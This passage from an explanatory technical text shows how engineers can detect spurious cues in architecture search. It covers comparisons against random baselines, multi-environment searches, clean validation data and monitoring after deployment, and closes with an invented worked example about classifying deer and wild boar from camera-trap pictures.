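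To check whether a cue does harm, engineers can calculate the search's relative improvement over random architectures on familiar data and again after a shift. If the selected architectures average 94% accuracy and random ones 91%, the improvement is 3.3%. If they average 72% and 76% in a new environment, it is −5.3%, so the search favoured designs that the shift hurts more than most. The comparison cannot reveal a cue that every architecture relies on equally. It also needs enough random architectures to give a reliable average. The accuracy of Yang and colleagues' 214 random designs had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, but the spread may be larger after a shift. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average would be 1.8 points for eight designs and 1.1 for 20.

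Repeating the whole search in several environments tests whether the designs it selects depend on where the data came from. This check takes the most resources, because each environment needs enough labelled data for its own search. Each environment also needs several searches, because two runs on the same data can produce different designs.

Wijaya compared the best designs from 13 of the agent-run searches. Designs found on the same kind of data, such as molecules, resembled one another more than designs found on different kinds. This pattern would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004, from 10,000 shuffles of the data labels). Because the designs also transferred well between the kinds of data, Wijaya attributes the differences to the path each search happened to take. Finding different best designs in different environments is therefore weak evidence of a spurious cue, unless each design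 also does worse in the other environments. Finding similar designs doesn't rule out a spurious cue, since all the environments may share it.

### Searching on cleaner data

Engineers can also prevent some bad choices by guiding the search with better validation data. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift*, from June 2026, did this for versions of CIFAR-10 deliberately altered so that 40% of the training labels were subject to noise and the largest training class was 20 or 100 times as big as the smallest.

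The search tried 100 designs for the network that weights the training pictures. It scored each by the classifier's accuracy on 500 validation pictures with correct labels and equal numbers per class, the same distribution as the test set. Another 500 clean pictures trained the weighting network. The standard design, which needed no search, used all 1,000 for training. The table gives average test accuracy over three runs. "Wrong class" means that mislabelled pictures always received one particular wrong label, and "random class" that their new labels were random:

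| Type of label noise, class imbalance | Standard design | Largest design | Search winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class, 20 to 1 | 73.8% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Wrong class, 100 to 1 | 59.9% | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| Random class, 20 to 1 | 74.4% | 73.2% | 75.9% |
| Random class, 100 to 1 | 55.2% | 58.0% | 61.4% |

The search helped even though it took half of the clean pictures away from training. Part of the gain came from using a bigger network, and on CIFAR-100 the gains were mostly below 1 point. The experiment did not include the same search with noisy, unbalanced validation data, so it doesn't show how much the clean validation set contributed.

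The validation set was free only of the two planted defects. If most ships in CIFAR-10 appear on water, balancing the classes and correcting the labels does not remove that correlation. Engineers would have to balance the backgrounds within each class too. Dividing 500 pictures equally among four groups would give 125 per group, which is enough to reject a network that gets half of a group's pictures wrong but too few to tell which of two good networks is better.

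### Monitoring after deployment

Some cues fail only after deployment. The simplest form of monitoring tracks the network's inputs and predictions, but this can miss a complete failure. Suppose half of the pictures have a grass background, half show a cow, and the background matches the animal 95% of the time. If the match rate falls to 50%, both proportions can stay the same. A network that uses only the background will then still answer "cow" half of the time, but its accuracy will fall from 95% to 50%.

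Comparing the network's predictions with those of a second network can warn that the correlation has broken, without needing labels. In this example, suppose the second network uses the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the first network's. The two networks disagree on 18.5% of pictures while the correlation holds and on 50% after it breaks. A rise in disagreement doesn't reveal which network is wrong, and two networks that use the same cue will fail together without disagreeing.

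To measure accuracy, engineers need to label a random sample of the new pictures. If they check only those the network classified as "cow", they will never find the cows it missed. With 100 labels, a fall from 95% to 50% is obvious, but a fall to 90% is easy to mistake for chance. Monitoring detects errors only after they happen, so it can limit the damage but not prevent the first errors.

### The checks in order

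In this invented case, a conservation group wants to tell deer from wild boar in pictures from six camera sites. Deer mostly graze in meadows and boar mostly dig in mud, so the background could become a spurious cue.

1. The group uses sites 1 to 3 for the search, keeps site 4 for later choices and locks away the data from sites 5 and 6. It also sets aside 4,000 random pictures from sites 1 to 3. It decides in advance that a new network must beat the present one, the baseline, on average at sites 5 and 6, and reach 75% in its worst group.
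2. After the search, the group retrains the winner, the baseline and ten random architectures with three seeds each. The winner's validation accuracy is 94% and the baseline's is 91%.
3. On the 4,000 fresh pictures, the winner scores 93%, while the baseline and the average random architecture score 91%. The winner's lead has shrunk from 3 points to 2, but with a standard error of 0.45 points it is real.
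4. On 2,000 pictures from site 4, the winner scores 74%, the baseline 79% and the average random architecture 78%. Exactly one of the winner and the baseline is right on 20% of the pictures, so their 5-point difference has a standard error of 1 point. At this site, the search did worse than a random choice.
5. The group sorts the 4,000 fresh pictures by animal and background. The two rare groups, boar in meadows and deer in mud, have 200 pictures each. The winner's worst-group accuracy is 54% and the baseline's is 76%, with standard errors of 3.5 and 3.0 points.
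6. The group swaps backgrounds in the fresh pictures. When it swaps them only between pictures of the same animal, the winner scores 91% and the baseline 89%. With random backgrounds, they score 75% and 83%. The background therefore accounts for a fall of 16 points for the winner and 6 for the baseline.
7. The group retrains both networks on pictures with random backgrounds. They now score 87% and 86% on the shuffled pictures, so the winner's design can learn the animals themselves. At site 4, the retrained winner beats the retrained baseline by 84% to 82%. The group chooses the winner, and site 4 no longer counts as a holdout.
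8. The group tests both retrained networks once on 3,000 pictures from each locked site. The winner leads by 82% to 80% at site 5 and by 85% to 84% at site 6. Its average lead of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 0.5. Its worst-group accuracy is 78%, based on 400 pictures. It meets both conditions, though with a standard error of 2.1 points its true worst-group accuracy could still be slightly below 75%.
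9. After installing the winner, the group labels 200 random pictures a month and runs the baseline alongside. The two networks normally disagree on about 15% of pictures. In the fifth month, after some cameras move to farmland, they disagree on 30%, and the winner's accuracy falls from about 83% to 70%. The baseline scores 76%, but with only 200 labels the 6-point difference could be chance. The group labels another 800 pictures, finds the same difference with a standard error of 1.7 points, and goes back to the baseline.
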